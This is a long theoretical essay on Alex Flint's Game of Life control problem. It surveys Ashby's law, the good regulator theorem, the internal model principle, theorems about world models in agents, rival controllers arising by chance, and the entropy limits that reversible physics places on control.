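V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, each measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. K is the variety that passive buffering removes, for example when a thick wall evens out changes in the weather.

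Suppose there are 64 possible disturbances, numbered 0 to 63, and the regulator can respond by subtracting 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56. In base-2 logarithms, the disturbances have a variety of 6 and the eight responses a variety of 3. Without buffering, there must be at least eight outcomes, a variety of 3, because the regulator has to use at least one response for eight or more disturbances, each of which then leads to a different outcome. The regulator can achieve this minimum by always subtracting the largest multiple of eight that doesn't exceed the disturbance, which leaves a number from 0 to 7.

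The example assumes that one response never turns two disturbances into the same outcome. In Life such merging is common, and the formula includes it in K. Flint's problem depends on merging because the picture has to cover the whole grid, including the controller, so the controller can't get rid of the variety of the fillings by storing it in its own memory.

Ashby's law can rule out a controller that has too few responses. But it applies equally to a controller that reasons its way to a response and one that looks it up in a table or, as in the example, calculates it with a single rule of arithmetic.

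### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made a bolder claim, that building a model is a necessary part of regulation. In their set-up, the system is in some state s, the regulator makes a response r, and the two together determine an outcome z. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes it as low as possible.

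The proof first shows that an optimal regulator never allows two different outcomes to follow from the same state. Suppose it did, and the two outcomes had overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the regulator chose the response that leads to the more common outcome a little more often, the probabilities might become 0.7 and 0.3. The entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Second, if several responses to a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without raising the entropy. The resulting regulator has exactly one response to each state, r = h(s), and Conant and Ashby count any such regulator as a model of the system.

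This is a very weak sense of "model". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that h could be constant, giving the same response in every state. A machine in Life that cleared everything in its path with one routine would therefore count as a model of the debris.

Entropy is also an odd measure of success for Flint's problem, because a controller that turned every grid into the same frowning face would score as well as one that always drew the same smiling face.

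Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators aren't models, but call them unnecessarily complex. So their theorem covers only regulators that are both optimal and as simple as possible. Flint's rules require neither, since a controller may be wasteful and may fail for 1% of fillings.

Their paper also distinguishes regulators that respond to errors from those that respond to causes. A cow does both. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat. But if icy air blows over it, nerves in its skin start the heating before its blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby consider responding to errors inferior because some error always remains. Greene's proposed cleaner responds to errors, since it restarts whenever its test glider fails to return. The remaining error needn't matter in Flint's problem, because the final picture only has to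 be close to the target.

The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, and people still disagree about whether it proves the claim in its title.

### When a regulator has to store a model

John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, thought the paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he objected that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state. A regulator that only passed on its input, so that r = s, would count as a model.

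Wentworth first replaced the state with sensor data, x. He showed that the simplest regulator that makes the best decisions behaves as if it had calculated the probability of each state given the data, P(s | x), and then used only those probabilities. But a regulator can behave this way without calculating the probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* goes further into imperfect knowledge and noise.

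To show that a model must exist inside the regulator, Wentworth made the data arrive in two stages. The regulator first receives x and stores a summary, m. It then receives y, which can change its task, and must choose an action using only m and y. The summary must be as small as possible without making the decisions worse. Wentworth proved that if y can set a rich enough range of tasks, m must contain exactly the probabilities P(s | x), in some encoding.

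The smallest summary doesn't distinguish two readings of x that imply the same probabilities, because the best action is the same for both whatever y turns out to be. If the range of tasks is rich enough, the summary has to distinguish readings that imply different probabilities, because their best actions differ for at least one task.

Suppose a machine in Life probes an object that must be either a block or a beehive, and the reading implies a 90%, 80% or 10% chance of a block. If the machine's only task is to destroy the object, and the same shot works on both kinds, it needn't store anything. But y might specify a different task, using the object as a target for construction gliders, which is worth trying only if a block is more likely than not. The machine then has to store one bit, to separate the 10% reading from the other two. It has to separate 90% from 80% only if another possible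 task is worth trying at 90% but not at 80%.

The theorem is hard to apply to Flint's problem because the order of events is different. Wentworth's regulator receives data before it knows its task, so it has to keep anything that might turn out to be useful. Flint's designer chooses the picture before the controller meets any debris, so the controller can discard information that doesn't bear on the picture. The corner also has so much room that the controller may not need to limit its use of memory. The theorem could still apply to parts of the job, if what a machine found at one site changed how it should use what it had learned at the previous one.

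### The internal model principle

A separate result from control engineering is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham set out for linear systems in 1976. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a certain kind of disturbance must contain something that can generate the same kind of signal.

Suppose an open window cools a room by 8 degrees, and a heater adds u degrees. The error is 8 − u. The controller stores u, starting from 0, and at each step adds half the current error to it. The stored number rises to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, approaching 8, so the error shrinks towards zero. Engineers call this controller an integrator because it adds up past errors. Once the error is zero, the stored number stays constant, as the disturbance does. In this sense, the controller contains a model of the disturbance.

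If the window opened steadily wider, so that the cooling grew by one degree per step, the error would settle at 2 degrees. To remove it, the controller would need a second integrator, so that its signal could keep growing steadily with no error. The controller has to match the disturbance, but it consists of one or two stored numbers and some addition, and few people would call it intelligent.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restated the principle for systems that move from state to state in discrete steps. They identified four assumptions:

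1. An environment that runs by itself disturbs a plant (the thing under control). The controller acts on the plant and can't affect the environment.
2. The controller succeeds. From any starting state, the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller's behaviour no longer depends on the plant.
4. From then on, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

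They proved from the first three assumptions that the controller models the whole system. The fourth gives the traditional conclusion that it models the environment. They consider the third assumption strong because a controller that has to keep reacting to noise violates it. They also find the fourth hard to justify.

By their definition, a controller models a system if one can label every state x of the system with a controller state μ(x), using all the controller's states, so that the labels keep step with the system:

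μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x)

Objects in Life can easily meet this condition. Suppose the finished face consists of blocks and blinkers that nothing disturbs. We can label each state of the grid with the phase of one blinker. The blinker changes phase whenever the grid advances one step, so that blinker alone is a model of the whole grid. Any block is also a model of the grid, because a block has only one state and every state of the grid gets the same label.

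Baltieri and colleagues explain that this kind of model exists in an outside observer's description and needn't be a mechanism inside the controller. They also proved that an observer can interpret any controller with such a model as doing Bayesian filtering, which means updating beliefs about a hidden state as observations arrive. But in this interpretation, the beliefs change over time to keep up with the hidden state and the observations make no real difference to them, so the filtering is very unlike perception.

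Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes a similar criticism of both this principle and the good regulator theorem. Both define an internal model so permissively that the definition covers systems that don't use one, so neither provides evidence that an agent needs one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, observe that artificial life has examples of agents that do their tasks with apparently no model.

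The principle doesn't fit Flint's problem well in any case. It assumes a source of disturbance that the controller can't affect, whereas a controller in Life has to destroy the debris that threatens it. Once the debris is gone, nothing outside the grid can bring it back.

### Coping with changed surroundings

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind use a stricter sense of "model", in which a model must contain the probabilities that govern what happens. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the earlier theorem, which concerns agents that cope with changes in their surroundings.

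The agent sees some of the facts, makes a decision and receives a payoff. An experimenter changes the surroundings, for example by fixing the value of a variable or by choosing at random between several such changes, and tells the agent about it. The agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls below that of the best possible decision rule. If the regret is at most δ after every such change, then for almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the surroundings, an observer can work out from the agent's decisions roughly which of the relevant variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. The errors shrink to zero as δ does.

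For example, suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp nine times in ten. An experimenter presses it every round but cuts the power in a fraction r of the rounds, so that the lamp stays dark. The agent knows r and bets on whether the lamp is lit. The chance that it is lit is 0.9 × (1 − r), which falls to a half when r is 4/9, so an optimal agent switches its bet from lit to dark at that point. Because the agent bets well for every r, an observer who sees where it switches can divide 0.5 by 1 − 4/9 to recover 0.9, the chance that the button lights the lamp when the power is on.

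Flint's controller doesn't have to cope with changes like these, because it faces a single known distribution, the coin flips. If it had to deal with fillings from many kinds of source, as Kosoy proposed, it would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Even then, the proof covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as bets and diagnoses, but a controller's job is to change its surroundings. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended to decisions that do affect the surroundings, but they didn't prove it.

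### Pursuing many goals

Richens and colleagues considered agents that do change their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

The agent receives a goal, which is either a list of subgoals to achieve in order or a choice between several such lists. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest list. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if its chance of achieving every goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance for that goal.

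Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, and let Q be an observer's estimate of it from the agent's choices. The theorem limits the error:

|Q − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. A failure rate of one half raises the limit at depth 51 only to 0.14. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

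The observer makes the estimate by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the agent has to try an action ten times, and each try succeeds with probability P. One goal is to get at most r successes, and the other is to get more than r. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. If P is 0.7 and r is six, an optimal agent chooses "more than six", which has a 65% chance. If r is seven, it chooses "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. If the observer sees the choice change at seven, it can infer that P is about 0.7.

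The theorem is less informative about rare events. If P is one in a million, the error at depth 51 could be 200 times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about them. Likewise, a controller might not need to know about the rarest objects in ash, provided they did little harm.

The result does not apply to short-sighted agents. The formula gives no useful limit when n is 1, and Richens and colleagues proved separately that if every goal is about the next step, an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing the probabilities. Such an agent only has to choose the action most likely to reach the goal immediately, so it makes the same choice whether two actions work with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 or of 0.31 and 0.3.

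Flint's task takes up to 10^60 steps, but it is shallow in the theorem's terms, because depth counts the subgoals a goal specifies, not the steps needed to achieve them. The goal "eventually produce a smiley face" has a depth of one. In the environments the theorem covers, an agent that acts at random is certain to reach any given state eventually, so it can achieve every goal of this form without a model. Flint's deadline rules out that method in Life, but the theorem's goals have no deadlines. Life also doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because an empty grid stays empty and no other state can lead to a Garden of Eden.

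The goals that retargetability supplies differ only in the picture, so they are not the missing goals. In Hobson's plan, for instance, a new picture changes the drawing formulas but not the way the machines clear debris. A design could be good at every picture even if no one could infer from its choices how collisions in Life turn out.

### Extensions and limits

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the theorem still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided δ is less than a half, and for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings.

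Cifuentes also proved a version for deterministic agents that uses only their choices between two lists of subgoals. For example, the agent might choose between seeing an action work once and seeing it fail seven times in a row. If P, the chance that the action works, is 0.2, the first has a 20% chance and the second a 21% chance, so an optimal agent chooses the seven failures. It would choose one success over eight failures, which have only a 17% chance. These two choices show that P is between about 0.188 and 0.203.

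The result about agents that can't fully observe their surroundings holds even if every state looks the same to them. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the actual states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof, the best strategy is to make one well-informed choice at the start and then move at random. An agent can therefore contain a model in the theorem's sense while perceiving nothing useful. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, an optimal agent needn't know anything about the underlying world.

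*World Models in Pieces* (2026) covers agents that aren't competent across the whole range of goals. Its proof constructs a second environment, with different probabilities, in which the same behaviour would also be good enough, so an observer who saw only the behaviour couldn't tell which environment the agent came from. The same is likely true of a controller with a single job, since its behaviour may suit many different environments.

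### A model without reasoning

Even if an agent meets all the conditions, these theorems don't show that it reasons. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that a model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

In the environment used in their experiments, a machine could contain a good model in the theorem's sense just by following a lookup table. The environment has 20 states and 5 actions, so there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. To estimate each one, the observer needs to see the agent's first move in roughly n choices. If n is 50, that comes to 100,000 moves in all. A designer who knew the probabilities could write those moves into a table, together with the best action for getting from each state to any other. The machine would then work much like the 0E0P metacell, by looking up numbers.

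A table would not be enough if the agent had to be good at every goal. By Cifuentes's formula, the same environment has roughly 2^2,000 goals of depth 10 that offer a choice between two lists, far more than the 10^40 cells in Flint's corner. An agent that could achieve nearly all of them would need some general method for working out its moves. If that method were planning with a model, it could reasonably be called cognition, but a controller that draws one picture in one known kind of debris doesn't have to be that versatile.

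## What if the environment contains rival controllers?

The case for a simple controller assumes that the rest of the grid is passive debris. Charlie Steiner objects that the grid could contain a rival controller, just like the designer's except that it is set to draw a frowning face. The finished grid can't show both faces, so at least one of the two controllers must fail, however intelligent they are.

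The problem remains even if the rest of the filling is random. Suppose the opposite corner contains an upside-down copy of the controller, as in Kennaway's counterexample, but coin flips set all the remaining cells. The copy is built to draw the same face upside down, and by symmetry it has the same chance of success as the original. The grid can't end up close to both pictures, so neither chance can be more than one half. This limit applies however clever the controller is, because the copy has the same design.

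Flint's requirement of success on most fillings answers Steiner only if rivals are rare.

### How often a rival would appear by chance

Cunningham gave a rough way to estimate how many copies of a pattern a random grid contains. In a grid of A cells, a pattern of n cells could sit in about A different positions. If a coin flip sets each cell, the pattern appears in any one position with probability 2^-n, so the expected number of copies is A / 2^n. That is more than one only if n is less than log2(A).

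Cunningham took the grid's area to be 10^120 cells, which gives a limit of about 398 cells, or nearly a 20-by-20 box. But Flint's grid has only 10^60 cells, so the limit is 199 cells, or a box of about 14 by 14. The correction strengthens Cunningham's conclusion that nothing smart will appear. Any particular 15-by-15 arrangement has only about one chance in 54 million of appearing anywhere in the grid. The chance is below 1% for a rival that needs 206 or more exact cells, so such rivals couldn't stop a controller from meeting the 99% threshold.

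A 14-by-14 box holds 196 bits, about as much information as 25 characters of text. Even Gosper's glider gun, which is 36 cells wide and 9 high, doesn't fit. Machines that compute are far larger. Ghassaei (2020) describes a "metapixel", a machine in Life that does the work of a single Life cell. One such machine is 2,048 by 2,048 cells, according to saharan, who made a zoomable display of Life running inside Life.

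Flint drew the corollary that if an intelligent pattern could fit into a billion cells, one should appear by chance in a grid of 2^1,000,000,000 cells. The same calculation works for other machines, assuming that every cell in the box has to be right:

| Pattern | Cells in its box | Grid in which to expect one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gosper's glider gun | 324 | about 3 × 10^97 cells |
| Metapixel | 4.2 million | about 10^(1.26 million) cells |
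| Flint's imagined intelligent pattern | 1 billion | about 10^(301 million) cells |
| Rendell's Turing machine | 6.6 billion | about 10^(2 billion) cells |

Cunningham added that the intelligent pattern would probably need protection from stray gliders. He suggested a border a million cells thick, with blocks scattered through it at a density of 0.1%. Blocks suit this purpose because a glider that hits a single block never produces new gliders and usually just moves or destroys the block, as a participant in *Life inside the game of life* explained. But the border would contain about 4 trillion cells, nearly all of which would have to be off. Although many different arrangements of blocks would work, that helps only slightly, and the grid would still have to grow from 2^(1 billion) cells to roughly 2^(4 trillion).

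These figures are easy to underestimate. *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, a 2011 discussion, asked whether an AI would appear on a random board 3^^3 cells wide. 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, so the board would have fewer cells than Flint's grid, and a given pattern could be expected to appear on it only if the pattern had no more than about 85 cells. The questioner later explained that they had probably meant 3^^^3, a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. A random board that wide would almost certainly contain every machine anyone has designed for Life.

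### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate counts exact copies of one pattern. If many variants of a rival would work equally well, rivals should appear once the share of all n-cell arrangements that work exceeds one in 10^60. Allowing for variants probably makes little difference in Life, where a single wrong cell can wreck a machine.

A more serious gap is that coin flips might produce a small seed that grows into a rival controller, just as the five-cell R-pentomino grows into dozens of objects. *The Online Life-Like CA Soup Search* can't rule this out, because it tested only a tiny fraction of the 2.6 × 10^120 possible 20-by-20 squares. But few seeds would survive the active soup around them.

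Growth from small beginnings is more plausible in a nearly empty field. According to a participant in the 2011 thread, William Poundstone's book *The Recursive Universe* reports that Conway expected living patterns to emerge, spread and evolve in huge random fields with perhaps one "on" cell in a billion. Gotts's chains of collisions are a step in that direction, but they have produced switch engines, not living patterns. For the coin-flip grid in Flint's problem, the estimate is good evidence that no rival will exist at the start, but weaker evidence that none will develop.

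### Which rivals a controller would meet

In a grid large enough to contain rivals, simple ones would greatly outnumber complicated ones. A rival that needs 100 more cells to be in exact states is 2^100, or about 10^30, times rarer. So if an unintelligent pattern can spread through ash, and is smaller than any intelligent pattern that can, a controller would mostly meet unintelligent rivals.

A participant in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* suggested that simple, robust expanding patterns, if they exist, would overwhelm large, slow structures such as intelligent agents. Another participant thought the smallest loops might be unbeatable in Evoloop, a cellular automaton in which loops copy themselves and compete for space. This participant suspected that when nothing limits resources, the best plan may be to expand as fast as possible.

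Ash obstructs rivals as much as it obstructs the controller. If no machine can clear it, a rival will stay where it started, but the controller will fail anyway. If some machine can clear it, both sides may be able to spread, in which case they will eventually meet.

### How much intelligence the contest adds

itaibn0's argument for a fixed design assumes that no intelligence arises elsewhere in the grid. If some does, itaibn0 agrees that the controller would have to overpower it and that this would reasonably take intelligence. This concedes a good deal to the AI hypothesis, at least for grids that contain intelligent rivals.

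itaibn0 argues, however, that most of the intelligence would then come from the environment. Someone who only wanted to predict what such a grid would turn into, with no interest in controlling it, would already need the concept of intelligence, because intelligent patterns would be among the things that appeared. The control problem then requires a controller only marginally more intelligent than those patterns.

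When Flint asked what this meant, itaibn0 compared it to chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference d between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 2300 has an expected score of about 0.85 against a player rated 2000. itaibn0 considers this 300-point gap marginal on a scale that runs from no strategy at all to perfect play. If the environment produces opponents rated 2000 and the controller needs a rating of 2300, the environment accounts for 2000 points of the intelligence the controller needs, and the control problem adds only 300.

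The exact split means little, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged but raise the environment's share from 87% to 91%. itaibn0's argument only requires the gap between a player with no strategy and one rated 2000 to be much larger than 300 points, which it surely is.

But 300 points may not be enough. If there are no draws, a player with that advantage still loses about 15 games in 100. Winning 99% of games takes an advantage of about 800 points. If the controller had to beat ten such rivals in separate contests, a 300-point advantage would give it only a 20% chance of winning all ten. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 1,200 points, which is hard to call a marginal advantage.

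But the controller starts with an advantage over its rivals. In Flint's grid it has 10^40 cells that someone has carefully arranged, whereas a rival that arose by chance would probably be close to the minimum size for a rival. A chess player who begins with several extra pieces can beat a much stronger opponent, so a controller with a large enough advantage might need less skill than its rivals.

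itaibn0 concluded that open-world control problems "need not be an efficient way of specifying intelligence". This counts against Flint's proposal to define AI by its influence. Drawing the same face over the same area could take very little intelligence in one grid and a great deal in another, depending on what else was there.

### Winning without being more intelligent

itaibn0 went further and suggested that the controller might be less intelligent than the rivals it defeats. It could make up the difference with stored answers to "NP-hard problems in military strategy". NP-hard problems are ones for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems get bigger. itaibn0's example is a group of gliders that is unusually good at breaking through a defensive barrier, and that one can find only by trying an enormous number of groups.

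A stored answer could save the controller a long search, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the group has 20 gliders, and each could have any of 1,000 combinations of lane and timing. There are 10^60 possible groups, so a rival that tested one per step would need Flint's entire time limit to test them all. The controller can store the right group in about 200 bits. The designer has to find that group first, but can do so before the start, when the time limit doesn't apply.

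Flint asked how the loser could be called more intelligent if the winner reliably outcompetes it. itaibn0 answered by distinguishing narrow from general intelligence. A successful controller must be better than its rivals at force or manipulation, but it could be worse at most other tasks. A controller that knew the right group of gliders would win battles without being any better at anything else.

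A chess endgame tablebase is a database that covers every position with seven or fewer pieces. A program that looks up its moves there will play those endings perfectly against any grandmaster. But it can't do anything else, so few people would conclude that it is more intelligent than the grandmaster.

itaibn0's distinction is sound, and on the narrow reading of the AI hypothesis, a controller that won in this way would be a counterexample even though its rivals were intelligent. The example is most convincing for force, however. A barrier may have a weakness whatever its owner is thinking, but to manipulate an intelligent rival, a controller would usually need to know what the rival wants and how it will react. A designer could store tricks for the kinds of rival they foresaw, but not for one whose aims and habits developed after the start.

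### Fixed strategies against opponents that adapt

A fixed strategy can still produce unpredictable moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock will lose every round once the opponent notices, but one who picks each move at random with equal chances will break even on average, even if the opponent knows this strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees the best average result they can secure against a perfect opponent.

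This has two limits. The guaranteed result may be poor, as it is for the controller that faces its own copy and can't do better than one half. The strategy may also be far too large to write down as a list of moves. A controller could work out its moves from a shorter rule, but if that rule involved studying each opponent and planning against it, the controller would have inner intelligence even though its program never changed.

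An opponent in Life could exploit a simpler routine. If it noticed a stream of gliders with a fixed period, it could block the stream with a beacon, though an irregular stream should get through. It could also fool the spark-testing cleaner with objects designed to send back a false all-clear glider. The participant in *Life inside the game of life* who proposed that cleaner pointed out this weakness, and said they would much rather try to break someone else's "foolproof" cleaning method than invent one.

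Nothing in Life is random after the start, so an unpredictable controller would have to calculate its choices from a stored number or from the debris it met. A stored number is risky if every copy of the controller shares it, because a rival that took one copy apart could predict the others. Debris would be a safer source because it differs from place to place.

A long contest favours a rival that can learn. Gliders could cross Flint's grid about 10^29 times before the deadline. If a rival made one new kind of attack per crossing, and each had one chance in 10^20 of getting through, more than a billion would succeed. A fixed defence could survive this only if it had no exploitable weakness or could repair the damage faster than the rival caused it. A controller that relied on stored attacks would do better to win early, before its rivals had grown or learned much. It would also have to leave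 no survivors, because a rival that had recorded a successful group of gliders could reuse it without repeating the search.

Strong defences would also hinder an intelligent controller. One participant in the 2011 thread guessed that AIs would take over huge areas of a random board but that defensive patterns built by other AIs would stop them. In that case no single AI would control the whole board, and greater intelligence might only move the borders between their areas.

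A controller could also adapt without any of its machines thinking. If its copies varied slightly and the more successful ones left more descendants, the population would change in response to its rivals, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Natural selection would then continue the design process after the controller started running, which blurs the line between inner and outer intelligence. It would also put the picture at risk, because a copy that stopped working on the face could put all its resources into spreading. Over many generations, its descendants might replace the machines that still carried the design.

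## Would an answer in the Game of Life hold in our physics?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on Flint's essay that our physics, unlike Life, is reversible, meaning that every state has exactly one predecessor, and conserves energy, mass and momentum. He concluded from reversibility that the control problem must be impossible on average in a world like ours, so a controller could succeed only if its surroundings met some condition, such as being sparse.

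### Erasing disorder and moving it

A machine in Life can destroy a block without leaving any trace of where the block was. Grids that differed only in where the block was then become identical, and the disorder is gone. Alex Altair, another commenter, took this as a good reason to believe that some machine can clear ash.

A reversible world can't turn most messy states into tidy ones, as Flint explained in a reply. Two different states can never turn into the same one, so if the world could now be in any of a million states, there are still a million states it could be in at any later time. Tidy states have short descriptions, and far fewer states have short descriptions than long ones, so there aren't enough tidy states for most messy states to turn into.

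A machine in a reversible world can still tidy up part of its surroundings. Suppose it has a memory cell m that is off and meets a debris cell r that is equally likely to be on or off.

1. It senses the debris by flipping m if r is on. Now m matches r.
2. It acts by flipping r if m is on. Now r is off, whatever it was before.

Both steps are reversible. The debris cell is now clean, but the memory cell holds the random bit. The machine can't clear the memory cell without moving that bit somewhere else, so it needs a second clean memory cell to clean a second debris cell.

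The commenter Ben described such clean cells as fuel. A controller in our universe needs enough fuel for its task, and it can look for more along the way. But Ben noted that anything it finds can usually serve as either fuel or canvas, not both, because fuel absorbs disorder and the canvas has to end up ordered.

### A limit on what the corner can do

Christiano didn't put a number on the limit, but one can derive it from these assumptions:

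- The grid has N = 10^60 cells with two states each. Its law is reversible for the grid as a whole, and nothing crosses the edges.
- The designer sets all c = 10^40 cells in the corner without seeing the rest.
- A fair coin flip sets each of the other N − c cells.

Entropy measures how much is unknown about a state. At the start, the entropy of the whole grid is N − c bits, one for each coin flip. A reversible law never merges two possible states, so the entropy is still N − c bits after any number of steps.

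The entropies of the individual cells add up to at least the entropy of the whole grid, so their sum can't fall below N − c. In pure static the sum is N. The corner can therefore lower it by at most c bits, an average of c/N = 10^-20 bits per cell.

If a cell is on with probability 1/2 + δ, its entropy is about 2δ²/ln 2 bits below the maximum of one bit. A gap of 10^-20 bits gives a δ of about 6 × 10^-11. Static would match a given picture in 50% of its cells on average, and the best possible controller could raise this to about 50.000000006%.

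A counting argument limits the chance of success. About 2^(0.08 × 10^60) grids match a given picture in at least 99% of cells. Each has only one predecessor, so at most that many of the 2^(10^60 − 10^40) possible fillings can lead to a match. The chance is no more than about 2^(−0.92 × 10^60). Accepting a fainter picture, matching in only 60% of cells, would raise this limit to about 2^(−0.03 × 10^60).

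This limit doesn't depend on how the controller works, so intelligence can't help. A controller could use its whole budget in one place and keep about 10^40 cells in perfect order, but the resulting picture would be no larger than the corner where the controller started. The AI hypothesis would then be only vacuously true, as it would be in Life if nothing could clear ash. The limit doesn't apply to Life because an enormous number of different grids can lead to the same one.

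### Surroundings that would allow control

Donald Hobson, who proposed the sweeping wall for Life, asked why Flint made the surroundings random. In a universe that can't destroy information, random surroundings have the highest possible entropy. Hobson argued that AI is possible in our universe only because the universe started with low entropy. A fair version of the control question for our physics would therefore give the controller orderly surroundings.

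Under a reversible law, the amount of disorder limits how much of the grid the picture can fill. If a random 11% of the cells outside the corner are on, each cell has an entropy of about half a bit. The controller would have to pack this disorder into at least half of the grid, leaving at most half for the picture. If only one cell in a thousand is on, the disorder could fit into a little over 1% of the grid.

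If the law also preserves the number of "on" cells, the surroundings have to supply material as well as order. A grid with one "on" cell in a thousand has plenty of room for disorder, but it can't produce a face whose dark parts fill a tenth of the grid, because that takes a hundred times as many "on" cells. Hobson gave a similar example from our physics, where no controller could reach a state with many negative charges and no positive ones. Large solid lumps in empty space would supply both order and material.

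By Landauer's principle, resetting one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Resetting 10^60 bits would take at least 3 × 10^39 joules, roughly what the Sun gives off in 240,000 years. Real machines use far more than the minimum, but our universe has a great deal of fuel, so the principle doesn't rule out large-scale control.

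The need for fuel weakens one argument for simple controllers. In Life, a cleaner that tests one cell at a time and starts again after each accident wastes only time, and it has plenty. In a reversible world, each accident also creates disorder that the machine has to put somewhere, so a routine that has many accidents could run out of fuel long before the deadline.

A controller in our world must therefore find fuel and use it without wasting it, but it may not need to reason. A tree collects sunlight by a method that evolution built into it, and a designer could build a fuel-collecting method into a machine if the fuel came in a few familiar forms. Reasoning would matter more if the fuel were hard to recognise or extract, which again depends on how varied the surroundings are.

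A negative answer in Life might not carry over either. Christiano thinks conservation laws are fundamental to how we build and defend structures. A glider can wreck a large machine in Life, but where energy is conserved, a small projectile can do so only by releasing energy that was already there, like a spark in gunpowder. Solid matter in our world can therefore survive many collisions. Even if no machine could withstand Life's ash, a machine in our physics might withstand the debris around it.

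### Reversible automata

Flint asked for an automaton that was both reversible and conservative, and Oscar Cunningham suggested Critters. Critters divides the grid into two-by-two blocks and shifts the division by one cell diagonally after each step. A block with exactly two "on" cells stays the same. In every other block all four cells flip, and if three were on, the block also rotates 180 degrees. Different blocks always produce different results, so the rule is reversible. A block with k "on" cells ends up with 4 − k, so the total number of "on" cells is the same every second step.

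Christiano wondered why people discuss Life so much more than Critters. Cunningham replied that Critters has a more complicated rule, which makes it a worse example of complexity arising from simplicity, and that self-replication is harder to demonstrate there. Any replicator in Critters, unlike those in Life, would have to be fed.

Christiano also suggested second-order automata, in which the next grid depends on both the present grid and the previous one. One simple version applies Life's rule to the present grid, then flips every cell that was on in the previous grid. The rule is reversible, because any two successive grids determine the one before them. Suppose a single cell is on and the previous grid was empty. Life's rule turns the cell off. At the next step, Life's rule leaves the empty grid empty, but the cell was on in the previous grid, so it flips back on. The cell goes on flickering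 for ever, whereas in Life it would disappear permanently. Christiano wasn't sure whether automata of this kind would also conserve energy and momentum.

Alex Altair's *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022) took up the idea and recommended Critters, the billiard ball computer and the Single Rotation Rule. Altair thought reversibility would bring most of the other properties that Life lacks. For example, two gliders in Life can collide and vanish, but under a reversible rule something has to move away from the site of the collision. He argued that a finite board with a reversible rule must eventually return to its starting state, which would be impossible if two spaceships started far apart and their remains never left the place where they met.

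A commenter on Altair's essay went further, arguing that long-term optimization is impossible in a finite reversible world because the world visits all accessible states equally often. Another commenter replied that the choice of starting state determines which states are accessible, so a designer can still influence the long run. The world's eventual return to its starting state doesn't rule out Flint's task either, because a grid of 10^60 cells has 2^(10^60) states and could take vastly longer than 10^60 steps to return.

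Running Life inside a reversible world would not avoid the entropy limit. A computer there could simulate a patch of Life, but whenever two Life states merged, the computer or its surroundings would have to keep a record of the difference. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, distinguish this kind of local simulation from global simulation, in which one automaton imitates the whole of another. In a global simulation, each block of cells stands for a nearby cell or group of cells. Some reversible automata can run any computation locally, but none can globally simulate an irreversible automaton. A controller that works in Life therefore can't be carried over to a reversible world just by simulating Life everywhere.

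Cotler and colleagues also built an automaton that can run any computation but can't support non-trivial self-replication. Its computers are Turing-machine heads that mark each cell they leave with an arrow. A head halts if it gets close to another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked, so no information passes between heads. A world can therefore permit computers without permitting machines that copy themselves, which a controller that relies on copies would need.

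### Worlds in which any region is controllable

Vanessa Kosoy thought Life wasn't the best example for Flint's question, and pointed to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*. Aaronson imagines a universe of "ivory-tower, eggheaded nerds" whose computers can tackle deep problems in mathematics. But the nerds can't build a shelter against a hail of "on" cells, or even find out whether the hail is there.

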